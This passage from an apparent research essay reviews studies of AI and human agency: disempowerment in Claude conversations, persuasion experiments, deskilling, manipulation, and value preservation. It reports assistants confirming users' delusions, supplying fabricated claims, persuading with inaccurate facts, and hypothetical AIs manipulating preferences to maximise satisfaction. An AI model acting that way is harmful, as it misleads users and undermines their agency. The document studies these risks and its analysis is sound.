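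The tests about important decisions raise the opposite problem. The user says she will act on the answer and explains why she wants the assistant to decide, for example because she is under stress. Most assistants hesitated and then recommended something, which lowered their scores. But a person who gets advice she wants has not obviously lost agency, and on Frankfurt's account she may have lost none.

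Human raters also disagreed about what supports agency. When 468 people marked 900 of the answers, a typical rater's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The o3 model's marks were closer to the human average, with an agreement of 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. Each test is a single message from an invented user, so the scores measure how assistants respond, not what happens to the people who use them.

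### Distorted beliefs, judgements and actions

*Who's in Charge*, a study led by a researcher at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 60 percent were with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their values, or their actions do not fit those values.

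Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she doesn't really rank them that way. Or she might ask it to draft a public comment and then send a draft that misstates her view.

This definition leaves out much of what other accounts of agency include. It allows a prisoner with hardly any options to count as fully empowered, along with someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Deference does not by itself count as disempowerment either, so people in the adviser case would not be disempowered as long as the advice was accurate and fitted their values.

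The researchers could seldom tell from transcripts what a person's values were, so they mainly measured the potential for distortion. They had Claude Opus 4.5 grade each conversation from "none" to "severe". In severe cases involving beliefs, the AI confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. In severe cases involving value judgements, the user systematically hands moral questions to the AI, and in those involving actions, the user lets it make many decisions in different parts of their life.

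Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would mean about 76,000 such conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5 percent of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1 percent for software development, which accounted for about 40 percent of all use.

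In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users that relatives or intelligence agencies really were stalking them. In others, it wrote full romantic messages for users to send and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Most users in such conversations had asked for this kind of answer.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users sent messages Claude had drafted, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to say so.

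### Approval and agency

Claude users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did interactions in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret.

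That pattern makes sense, because people who hold a false belief don't know it is false. So high approval is poor evidence that an assistant leaves people's agency intact. It is not evidence of harm either, since people may just be grateful for help with personal troubles. People who rate answers may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer.

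The gap matters because developers train assistants partly with preference models, which predict the answers people will like. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations designed to draw disempowering answers from an assistant. They kept the 360 most likely to succeed and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing the reply that a preference model scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. It offered little protection against disempowering replies, but it did not make them more common, as training on raw ratings might have done.

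*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) finds that people who use chatbots daily often say AI has increased their agency, and that this perception helps explain why they keep using them. Many may be right. For example, someone who could never have written a complaint to her landlord can now write a good one. But the perception may also be mistaken, as when a chatbot convinces a man that he is uncovering a conspiracy and he feels more in charge of his life.

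*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) rates how much of the work the person does in about 250,000 chatbot conversations, on a five-step scale from AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72 percent of conversations, the human led and the AI assisted. In 18 percent, the AI worked alone or with minimal human input, mostly on tasks such as producing documents. This is reassuring about who directs the work, but a person who leads an entire conversation can still come away misinformed.

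### Whether people lose skills

People who stop practising a skill may be unable to take the work back from an AI, or to notice when the AI does it badly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an image-recognition system that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and they used it on some days but not others.

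In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4 percent (145 of 648). That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. With AI, the rate was 25.3 percent, also lower than before the system arrived, though that difference could be due to chance.

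Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the system and paid less attention without it. But Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if the clinics had never introduced AI.

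*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway, who performed 5,013 examinations before, while and after using an AI detection system. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28 percent of examinations before using the system and 27 percent after they stopped. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 32 to 40 percent with AI and was 36 percent afterwards, not significantly different from their starting rate.

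The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. But three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

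Results outside medicine suggest that how people use AI matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), volunteers solved logic puzzles alone, then with simulated AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. But they chose whether to ask, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. For most of them, stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill, but this was not true of users who also appeared on the rosters of elite contests. The paper attributes the difference to these contests selecting people who use AI to supplement their practice rather than replace it.

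Better evidence will be hard to get. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that datasets with millions of observations of AI use don't record what users learned, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

### Political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. People who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to the position it argued for than people who had no such conversation. The difference was 10.5 points for GPT-4.5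 and 9.1 for Grok 3. In a follow-up to an earlier GPT-4o experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

Giving a model personal information about the person it was talking to, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, made it less than one point more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, and models that made more checkable claims were more persuasive. But that instruction also reduced the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

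*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments comparing newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled humans. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages.

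Talking to AI also led people to give more to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the charity experiment, AI no longer had a detectable effect on giving.

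Shifts of this size show influence rather than control, since 48 percent of the people who began by opposing the AI's position ended up supporting it. Participants had also agreed to take part in a paid study, and few voters would spend 15 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. A greater worry for agency is that participants could hardly tell when an AI or a human was misinforming them. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied. Whether a change of mind produced this way is legitimate is partly a philosophical question.

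### From today's users to superintelligence

These studies give developers a reason not to rely on users' approval when training more capable systems. People liked conversations that may have distorted their beliefs, and they failed to notice false claims. A superintelligence that learned to maximize approval could presumably find answers that were both more pleasing and more disempowering than Claude's. That is an inference, though, and the test of the preference model shows that training doesn't have to reproduce the bias in users' ratings.

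Trends among current models are a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave. In *HumanAgencyBench*, newer models asked more clarifying questions, but Claude's scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from about 90 percent to between 12 and 24 percent within about a year. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only 1.6 points more persuasive, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o. Neither figure covers an adviser that could predict how each person would respond to anything it might say. The models in those experiments became only slightly more persuasive when they knew whom they were talking to.

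The studies also measure individuals, mostly over minutes or months, whereas gradual disempowerment would happen to institutions over years. Loss of agency at one level doesn't imply loss at the other. In a benefits office, every clerk might have accurate beliefs, undiminished skills and a well-behaved assistant, while the office approved whatever its AI system decided because nobody had time to review the files. Conversely, someone could let a chatbot write all their love letters without losing their vote.

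None of this research would detect the overseer, because it has never needed to act and so would leave no trace in anyone's conversations. Under the ruling few, the subjects' homework assistants could still receive the highest scores for encouraging learning. To find out whether people still control an institution, researchers would need different records, such as how often the clerks overrule the system and whether the applicant then gets a different decision.

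## Whether a choice is still yours when an AI can predict and shape it

Researchers in the persuasion experiments could measure how far AI moved opinions on average, but they could not predict which participants would change their minds. A superintelligent adviser might know whether each sentence it could say would change a particular person's mind. Even if it never lied, people who listened to it might no longer be making their own decisions.

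*Is “Control” of a Superintelligence Possible?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, presents a bleak version of this worry. If a superintelligence could predict people better than they can predict themselves, and could bring about any outcome, then any choice they faced would be "predetermined". A well-designed system might keep putting people in situations where they had to deliberate, so that they still felt in control, but humans would have stopped acting as real agents once they had built it.

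### The argument from prediction

Set out in steps, the argument is this.

1. The adviser foresees what you would decide after each thing it might say.
2. It must say one of those things or stay silent, and it foresees the effect of silence too.
3. So whatever it does, it selects your decision.
4. A decision that someone else has selected is not your own.
5. So the decisions you make with such an adviser are not your own.

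Suppose 1,000 patients are deciding whether to have a treatment. If an AI adviser truthfully tells them that 90 of every 100 people who have it are alive five years later, 80 percent accept. If it instead tells them, also truthfully, that 10 of every 100 die within five years, only 30 percent accept. Assuming that anyone who would accept after hearing the second description would also accept after hearing the first, 300 patients would accept and 200 would refuse whichever one they heard. The other 500 would accept only if they heard the first.

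A doctor who knows these percentages can get more patients to accept, but she can't tell which ones she has swayed, whereas the adviser can. When a woman who belongs to the 500 comes in, the adviser controls her decision, because what it chooses to say determines whether she accepts or refuses. She still controls whether she has the treatment. The adviser can't avoid this control by saying nothing, since it also knows which patients will accept and which will refuse if they hear no figures.

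### Foreseeing a decision and aiming at it

Doubting that an AI can predict people's choices doesn't help much. One reply on LessWrong suggests that chaos, in which tiny causes have large effects, may put some human affairs beyond any intelligence's control. That is plausible for an election ten years away, but less so for a patient's answer ten seconds from now. The adviser also doesn't have to be infallible. If it were right 95 percent of the time, it would misjudge only about 25 of the 500. Another reply describes an AI that deliberately limits how well it can predict people, because they dislike feeling that their choices are predetermined. But an adviser that didn't know which explanations confuse people would also explain things badly.

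The third step fails for the 500 patients who would make the same decision after either description. Foreseeing a decision selects it only if the adviser could have said something that led to a different one. But a real adviser could choose from far more than two true statements, and could also vary their order, tone and timing. Perhaps very few patients would make the same decision across all these variations. The adviser's control therefore depends partly on what its makers let it say.

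Whether a choice is still yours also depends on the adviser's reasons for its advice. According to a third LessWrong reply, an AI could predict exactly what people will decide without acting to bring about the decision it prefers. Whether it acts depends on how much "slack" there is in its preferences. An AI with no slack would arrange a man's surroundings so that he sipped his water at 10:04:22 rather than 10:04:25 if the earlier sip were better by a billionth of a percent. If it had plenty of slack, it would let him drink when he liked, even if it could predict when that would be.

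One test of whether an adviser is aiming at a particular decision is whether it would have said something else if it had foreseen a different effect. A weather forecaster knows that some people will cancel their picnics when she predicts rain, but she would predict rain anyway. An adviser is like the forecaster if it tells every patient how many people survive a treatment and how many die, always in the same order. If it mentions only the survivors, and only to patients who would otherwise refuse, it is steering them.

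A patient may not be in charge of her choice even when the adviser isn't steering it. If the adviser tossed a coin to choose between the descriptions, about 550 of the 1,000 patients would accept, but the coin would determine the choice for half of the 1,000. Hearing both descriptions helps more, because the patient's decision then depends less on the wording and more on how she feels about the risk. The adviser may still be able to predict her decision, and so might her sister, but a predictable decision can still be her own, just as a vegetarian's refusal of a steak is.

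However, somebody chose the rule. The company that makes the adviser may know that putting the survivors first raises acceptance by a few percent among a million patients. If it chose the order for that reason, the company is steering patients even though the adviser isn't.

The fourth step would lead to an absurd conclusion if it applied to every case of foresight. A doctor with thirty years' experience can predict fairly well how her patients will react to what she says, and she too has to say something. If that were enough to make their decisions hers, patients with good doctors would never make their own decisions. According to a LessWrong reply, all choices are predetermined anyway if the universe is deterministic, so the useful distinction is whether people decide with brains that nobody has deliberately tampered with.

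Still, the difference in degree between a doctor and a superintelligence could matter a great deal. The doctor is often wrong. Her patient can read her as well, and may notice when she is trying to sell him something. He can also talk to his brother, read a leaflet and ask a neighbour who had the same treatment, and they don't all favour the same choice. An AI adviser might be the only source that most people consult. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, notes that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

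Prediction alone doesn't take a choice away from anyone, but an AI adviser that picks its words for their predicted effect can. The better it predicts, the fewer people will be able to decide otherwise. But people also often pick their words for effect, such as when they comfort a friend or plead with him to stop drinking, and much of this is harmless or good.

### Four tests of legitimate influence

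One test is whether the adviser would be willing to disclose its method. Askell and Carlsmith consider it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects them to be upset if they found out. The adviser that mentions only the survivors would have to tell the woman, "I left out the deaths because you would have refused," and she would probably be upset. A doctor who says "I'm pressing you because I'm worried" has already disclosed the method.

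But people differ in what upsets them. Someone who trusts the adviser completely may not mind anything it does, while a touchy man may resent learning that his doctor lowered her voice to calm him. Askell and Carlsmith offer the test only as a heuristic. The test becomes stricter if the adviser actually discloses its method before the person decides. If the woman hears about the missing figure and still wants the treatment, the omission no longer explains her choice. Disclosure takes time, though, and nobody could listen to an explanation of every word choice.

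Asking whether the person endorses the influence afterwards is also an inadequate test, as an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her worries and helps her order fast food. In the end Alice is truly content and approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her when she made the original request.

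A person's later endorsement of a change in their values doesn't show whether the change came from manipulation or good teaching. A successful manipulator wins that endorsement by changing the person who does the judging, and so does a good teacher who gives a bored pupil a taste for Bach that the pupil later values. Relying only on the person's earlier judgment would wrongly rule out good teaching, since the bored pupil would have chosen to cancel the lessons.

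A third test is how the influence works. Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as influence through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This definition is partly circular because it relies on the word "illegitimate", but they also give examples. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and argue. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It must not bribe people to believe something or exploit psychological weaknesses.

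In the treatment case, both descriptions give the patient evidence, so neither obviously bypasses her reason. But they contain the same information, so if she accepts after one and would refuse after the other, she is responding partly to the wording. An adviser that picks the description by its effect on her choice is exploiting that weakness. Giving her both would let her see that they are equivalent.

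The test is less useful against someone who steers entirely with good arguments. A barrister can choose which true facts to dwell on and win a case without bypassing the jury's reason, which is why courts hear from both sides. Askell and Carlsmith partly address this by also forbidding Claude to create false impressions through selective emphasis, but they let it choose what to emphasize in order to be kind. If someone's pet has died of an illness that a vet could have treated earlier, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it may point out that things look clearer in hindsight. They would also let Claude withhold a treatment's odds of success from a patient who wants to explore a diagnosis without hearing them. These exceptions are humane, and both require Claude to judge what a person would want to hear.

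Finally, one can ask whether the influence leaves other options open. A patient who has two weeks to reconsider is harder to trap than one who must sign today. But people who always follow the adviser won't use the extra time, and a second opinion adds little if it comes from another copy of the same system. Askell and Carlsmith suggest a better test of dependence, which is whether people's trust is "suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted". Relying on AI can be healthy if it passes this test, just as people rightly rely on doctors and encyclopedias that they can't check in detail. A hospital could check whether patients stop following an adviser after its advice gets worse. If they would follow it regardless, they have lost the ability to dismiss it, even if they still have the legal right to.

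### Training an AI not to use people's minds as a means

People can apply these tests to an adviser, but engineers have also tried to build something similar into an AI's training, so that it has no incentive to steer people. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Ranking them at all might be unethical, so developers can't simply reward an AI for giving people the right ones.

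Their method has three steps. The developers first decide which parts of the world are delicate. Then they estimate how those parts would develop if the AI took some default action. They can simulate this, assume a typical rate of change, or just freeze the present state. Lastly, they score each action the AI might take as if the delicate parts had followed that default course. If a is an action, ā the default action and Z the delicate part of the world, ordinary training scores a by

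U(a, Z under a),

while a path-specific objective scores it by

U(a, Z under ā).

The action can still earn reward by other routes, but it can't earn any by changing Z.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the robot could push him into the river. An ordinary robot pushes him and collects 10. A robot with the path-specific objective scores the short way as if he were still standing there, so pushing him gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way. In such a simple world the designers could penalize pushing instead, but nobody knows how to specify a penalty for every bad way to change a person's mind.

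A hospital could apply the same idea to its adviser. Suppose the adviser earns a point whenever a patient accepts the treatment. Ordinary training favours quoting the survival figure, which earns it an average of 0.8 points per patient, compared with 0.3 for the other description. With a path-specific objective, the developers might score both descriptions as if patients had the attitude that a standard leaflet would have given them. If half of patients would accept after reading the leaflet, both descriptions score 0.5, and training no longer favours either.

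The adviser may still influence patients by accident. If the hospital also rewards short answers and the survival figure takes fewer words, the adviser will use it, and 80 percent of patients will accept. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive makes people safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning unintended side effects are unlikely to damage it.

Their experiment simulated a service that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever topics they see. By default, the service gradually made predictable users' tastes even more predictable. The path-specific objective slowed this drift but didn't stop it, and it didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations changed tastes a little, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed users the same topics more often. On a real service, the articles that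 best fit someone's current views might also radicalize them.

An adviser raises a more basic problem because it helps people mainly by changing what they believe. If its developers treated all of a patient's beliefs as delicate, a clear explanation would score no better than a muddled one. The developers would have to separate the beliefs the adviser should improve from the preferences it should leave alone, but a sentence such as "ten in a hundred die" affects both.

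### Which of a person's preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues ask what an AI should aim for if its actions can change what people want. In their model, a person's "cognitive state" at any moment covers their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own standard for scoring the AI's actions. Their question becomes hard to answer when no course of action is best by the standards of every state the person could end up in.

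In their main example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Before he believes in them, Bob scores being shown one at −100. Once he believes, he scores each further one at +100. If the AI maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, converting him makes the total positive by the third step (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100), and each later step adds another 100.

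Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and can't change back. If the changed person would be more satisfied on average in the long run, an AI that maximizes satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. For example, if a change lowers satisfaction by 100 points once and then raises it by 1 point a day, any AI that plans more than 100 days ahead will make it. Planning over shorter periods doesn't solve the problem, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets the next click but loses the user's trust later, which is one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

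They compare eight possible objectives.

| The AI aims to satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| The person as they are at the end | Nothing they wanted earlier counts, so manipulation is even more attractive |
| The person as they were at the start | Early preferences become locked in, even if the person would have changed their mind |
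| The person they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them grow beyond that, and may still influence them |
| The person at each moment, but without altering how their preferences develop | Often the AI can do nothing |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Influence that works at once, such as clickbait, still pays |
| One version of the person that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
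| Every version they could become, none of which may be worse off than without the AI | Often the AI can do nothing |

An AI that serves a person's original preferences can still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this wish encourages him to become one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it serves only his original preferences.

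When an objective counts the approval of people whom the AI has changed, the AI can earn approval by changing them. An objective that counts only a fixed set of preferences avoids this, but the AI will then satisfy those preferences even if it has to change the person to do so. The remaining option is to forbid influence, or to let every possible version of the person veto it. This protects Bob, whose present self vetoes the conspiracy theories. But for almost any useful action, some version of the person would usually object, so the AI does nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes such a test, developers should reconsider whether to build the system.

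The mathematics can't show which objective is right for Bob. As Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers could fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, such as that of a man who dreads learning to swim but would love it once he could. Carroll and colleagues also assume throughout that the AI knows exactly how people's preferences would change, so better knowledge would not remove the difficulty.

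Both this analysis and the path-specific method compare what the AI does with a default in which it does nothing, or does something harmless. One can at least imagine a recommender system's users without it. If the adviser does nothing, it stays silent, but silence also leads some patients to refuse and others to accept. If a woman has talked to the adviser every day since she was four, it has helped form all her preferences, and it is unclear what she would have wanted without it.

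Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved these problems. That is a fair point, but friends and doctors have much less power over the people they help than a superintelligence would.

### Changes that make someone a different person

Some choices are hard to judge even if nobody is trying to influence them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that before having a first child, people can't know what it will be like, and that having one may also change what they care about. So they can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking which they would prefer. Paul compares this to a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say they love it, but becoming vampires may have given them the tastes that make them love it. Paul suggests asking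 instead whether you want to discover who you would become.

An adviser that could predict both lives would not remove this difficulty. It might truthfully tell a couple that they would be glad if they had a child and also glad if they didn't. Hearing only one of these forecasts could tip their decision, just as hearing only one description of the treatment could. But the two descriptions were equivalent, while the forecasts are of different lives, and a couple who heard both would still have to choose between two future selves, each of whom would defend the life they had.

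In a series of posts, *The Value Change Problem*, the researcher Nora Ammann argues that demanding that AI leave people's values alone would also be a mistake. Ammann starts from three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems can increasingly affect how they change. Ammann concludes that AI should not cause illegitimate changes, but also should not prevent legitimate ones. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the abstract of a workshop talk by Ammann, applies both requirements to whole societies as well as individuals.

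The second requirement is easy to overlook. Suppose a twenty-year-old man has no patience with old people, but would develop some if he spent a winter looking after his grandmother. His AI assistant, which serves him as he is, finds her an excellent nursing home instead. It hasn't manipulated him, and he gets what he wants, but he stays as impatient as he was. An objective that serves people as they were at the start would keep everyone from changing in this way.

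To meet both requirements, developers need to know which changes are legitimate. Ammann tentatively suggests that a change is legitimate to the extent that people determine it for themselves. That rules out Bob's conversion and allows the vegetarian to give up meat after reading about farming. It doesn't resolve the case of Alice, who tried to determine her own future by telling her assistant to ignore what she would say later. The assistant must override either her current request for a burger or the instruction she gave because she foresaw that request.

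Anthropic largely leaves Claude to decide when influence is manipulative. Askell and Carlsmith admit that this can be hard to say, and want Claude to draw on its whole understanding of human ethics. They hope that AI will help people "to see more wisely and truly by their own lights". This may be the best a written document can do, since every fixed rule so far has failed in some simple case, but it makes the adviser the judge of its own influence. People can check that judgement when they understand what the adviser is doing, as with the two descriptions of a treatment, but not if the influence consists of ten thousand small choices of emphasis over twenty years.

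## What it could mean to preserve human values

People's values change even when nobody is trying to influence them. Aristotle, one of the most careful thinkers of his time, argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature and benefit from having a master. Most farming societies thought slavery natural and unobjectionable, according to *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the historian. Anyone who wants AI to preserve human values should be able to say whether an AI in Aristotle's time ought to have preserved his.

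Suppose the citizens of Athens in 330 BC had told a superintelligence to preserve their values. It could have kept the values they held at the time, the things they valued, or the processes by which they revised their values. Or it could have fulfilled their extrapolated values, meaning what they would have wanted if they had known more, reasoned better and reflected longer.

### Present values and valued things

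If an AI had preserved the values of ancient Athens' citizens, every later generation would have believed in slavery, and Athens would still have slaves today. The slaves might have objected, but the citizens probably wouldn't have thought to ask them.

The Athenians would have said that their values were better and therefore safer to freeze, as someone could say of ours today. Price and Vold, two philosophers at Cambridge, observe that people still do many terrible things to one another and to other sentient creatures. If people in 2500 think of our treatment of pigs as we think of slavery, they will be glad that nobody froze the values of 2026. Freezing looks more attractive when values are about to get worse, as they were in Germany in 1925, but people who freeze their values can't know which changes they are preventing.

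In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends keeping valuable things, which is different from keeping people's opinions about what is valuable. He argues for a bias towards retaining what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. Suppose a town's old theatre is worth 10 on some scale, and a developer offers to replace it with one worth 12. Someone trying to maximize value would accept. Cohen would keep the old theatre, because people can value it as the particular thing it is, and because some have a special relation to it, like a man who met his wife there. A review of Cohen's collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes this bias as non-absolute, so a replacement worth 100 might justify demolition.

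Other philosophers have tried to explain the same intuition without Cohen's principle. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) points out that someone who maximizes value can count a thing's history as part of its value. If the theatre's history adds 3 to its value, the theatre is worth 13, and the town should keep it. In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) traces the reason for keeping things to people's attachments, which are painful to break. If Quigley is right, this reason offers little protection against an AI that can change what people are attached to.

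Cohen's bias would have led the AI to protect the Parthenon and the festivals where actors performed Sophocles, but not slavery, because injustice has no value to retain. But the AI would have had to know that slavery was unjust, and few Athenians could have told it so. Their list of valuable things would have included well-run households full of slaves. Slaves also dug the silver that helped pay for the city's warships, so the AI could not have removed slavery and left everything else as it was.

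### Processes of revision and extrapolated values

An AI that preserved the processes by which people revise their values would have left the Athenians free to argue about slavery, as some already did. Aristotle mentions critics who thought it contrary to nature, and his contemporary Alcidamas wrote that nature has made nobody a slave. By stopping anyone from silencing Alcidamas, the AI might have brought abolition forward, but the slaveholders might also have kept winning the debate for two thousand years.

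The debate was unfair as well, because slaves and women could not vote in the assembly. An AI that preserved the assembly exactly would have preserved their exclusion. The processes must therefore be open to revision too, which makes it hard to say what the AI is preserving.

The AI would have realised the Athenians' extrapolated values by looking for mistakes behind the values they held. Aristotle's defence of slavery relied partly on the factual claim that some people cannot deliberate for themselves, and he would have lost that argument if he had learned that the claim was false. But an owner who simply liked having slaves might have gone on wanting them however much he learned. Philosophers disagree about whether extrapolation has a definite result. If it did lead to abolition, the AI would have freed the slaves on the basis of values that the citizens might not have recognised as their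 own.

Only the processes of revision require people to do anything, which matters in the three test cases.

| What the AI preserves | Overseer | Adviser | Ruling few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | Safe if it sees abandoning them as a grave mistake | Safe if it advises people to keep them | Only the rulers' values are safe |
| Valued things | Safe if it sees losing them as a grave mistake | Safe if it advises people to keep them | Safe while the rulers care about them |
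| Processes of revision | Survive, but people cannot act on some conclusions | Survive in form, though the adviser may settle the result | Lost for everyone else |
| Extrapolated values | Protected only from the worst mistakes | Within reach if the adviser knows them | Within reach only if the rulers want them |

### Whether value is fragile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving one item off a list of values could ruin the future. In his view, a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards people use to judge and revise their morals.

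Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without having helped anyone. A third makes real discoveries but has no consciousness, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky is not sure the third is possible.

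The claim depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose a good future has ten components, each scored from 0 to 1. Losing one component removes at most a tenth of the possible value if the scores are added, but all of it if they are multiplied. Yudkowsky thinks that more than one component, but not all, works like a multiplier. A powerful AI would probably also reduce any component omitted from its values to zero. For example, if novelty is omitted and takes any resources that the AI could use for something it values, the AI's best plan will contain no novelty.

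One objection is that any intelligent being would need something like boredom, since a mind that never tried anything new would miss better options. Yudkowsky replies that most such minds would explore only as long as it was useful, then repeat the best thing they had found. His argument is weaker if no single AI can arrange the whole future. If many people and AI systems with different goals had to bargain, some could include values that others left out.

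People also differ in their values. A monk and a professional gambler disagree strongly about novelty, but either might see some worth in a future shaped by the other. If small differences in values were enough to ruin the future, people would have almost as much to fear from each other as from AI. Yudkowsky could answer that the monk and the gambler share the same components of value but weight them differently. That makes his claim easier to believe but narrower, because only omitting a component entirely would then ruin the future.

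In 2009 it was natural to imagine programmers writing out human values and forgetting one. Today's language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can describe boredom as well as most people. This makes an accidental omission less likely, but an AI can describe a value without pursuing it.

Yudkowsky does not want to freeze present values. He would welcome a future full of strange beings whose lives he could never understand, as long as it had developed from human standards of improvement. An incomplete list of values is also much less dangerous if people can still add to it, so the fragility of value is a reason not to make any list final.

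### How values drift

Value drift occurs when people's values change over time without anyone choosing or endorsing the change. If each generation passes on 95 percent of its values, 36 percent (0.95²⁰) are left after twenty generations, or about 500 years. If each generation passes on 99 percent, 82 percent are left. To keep 90 percent for that long, each generation would have to pass on about 99.5 percent.

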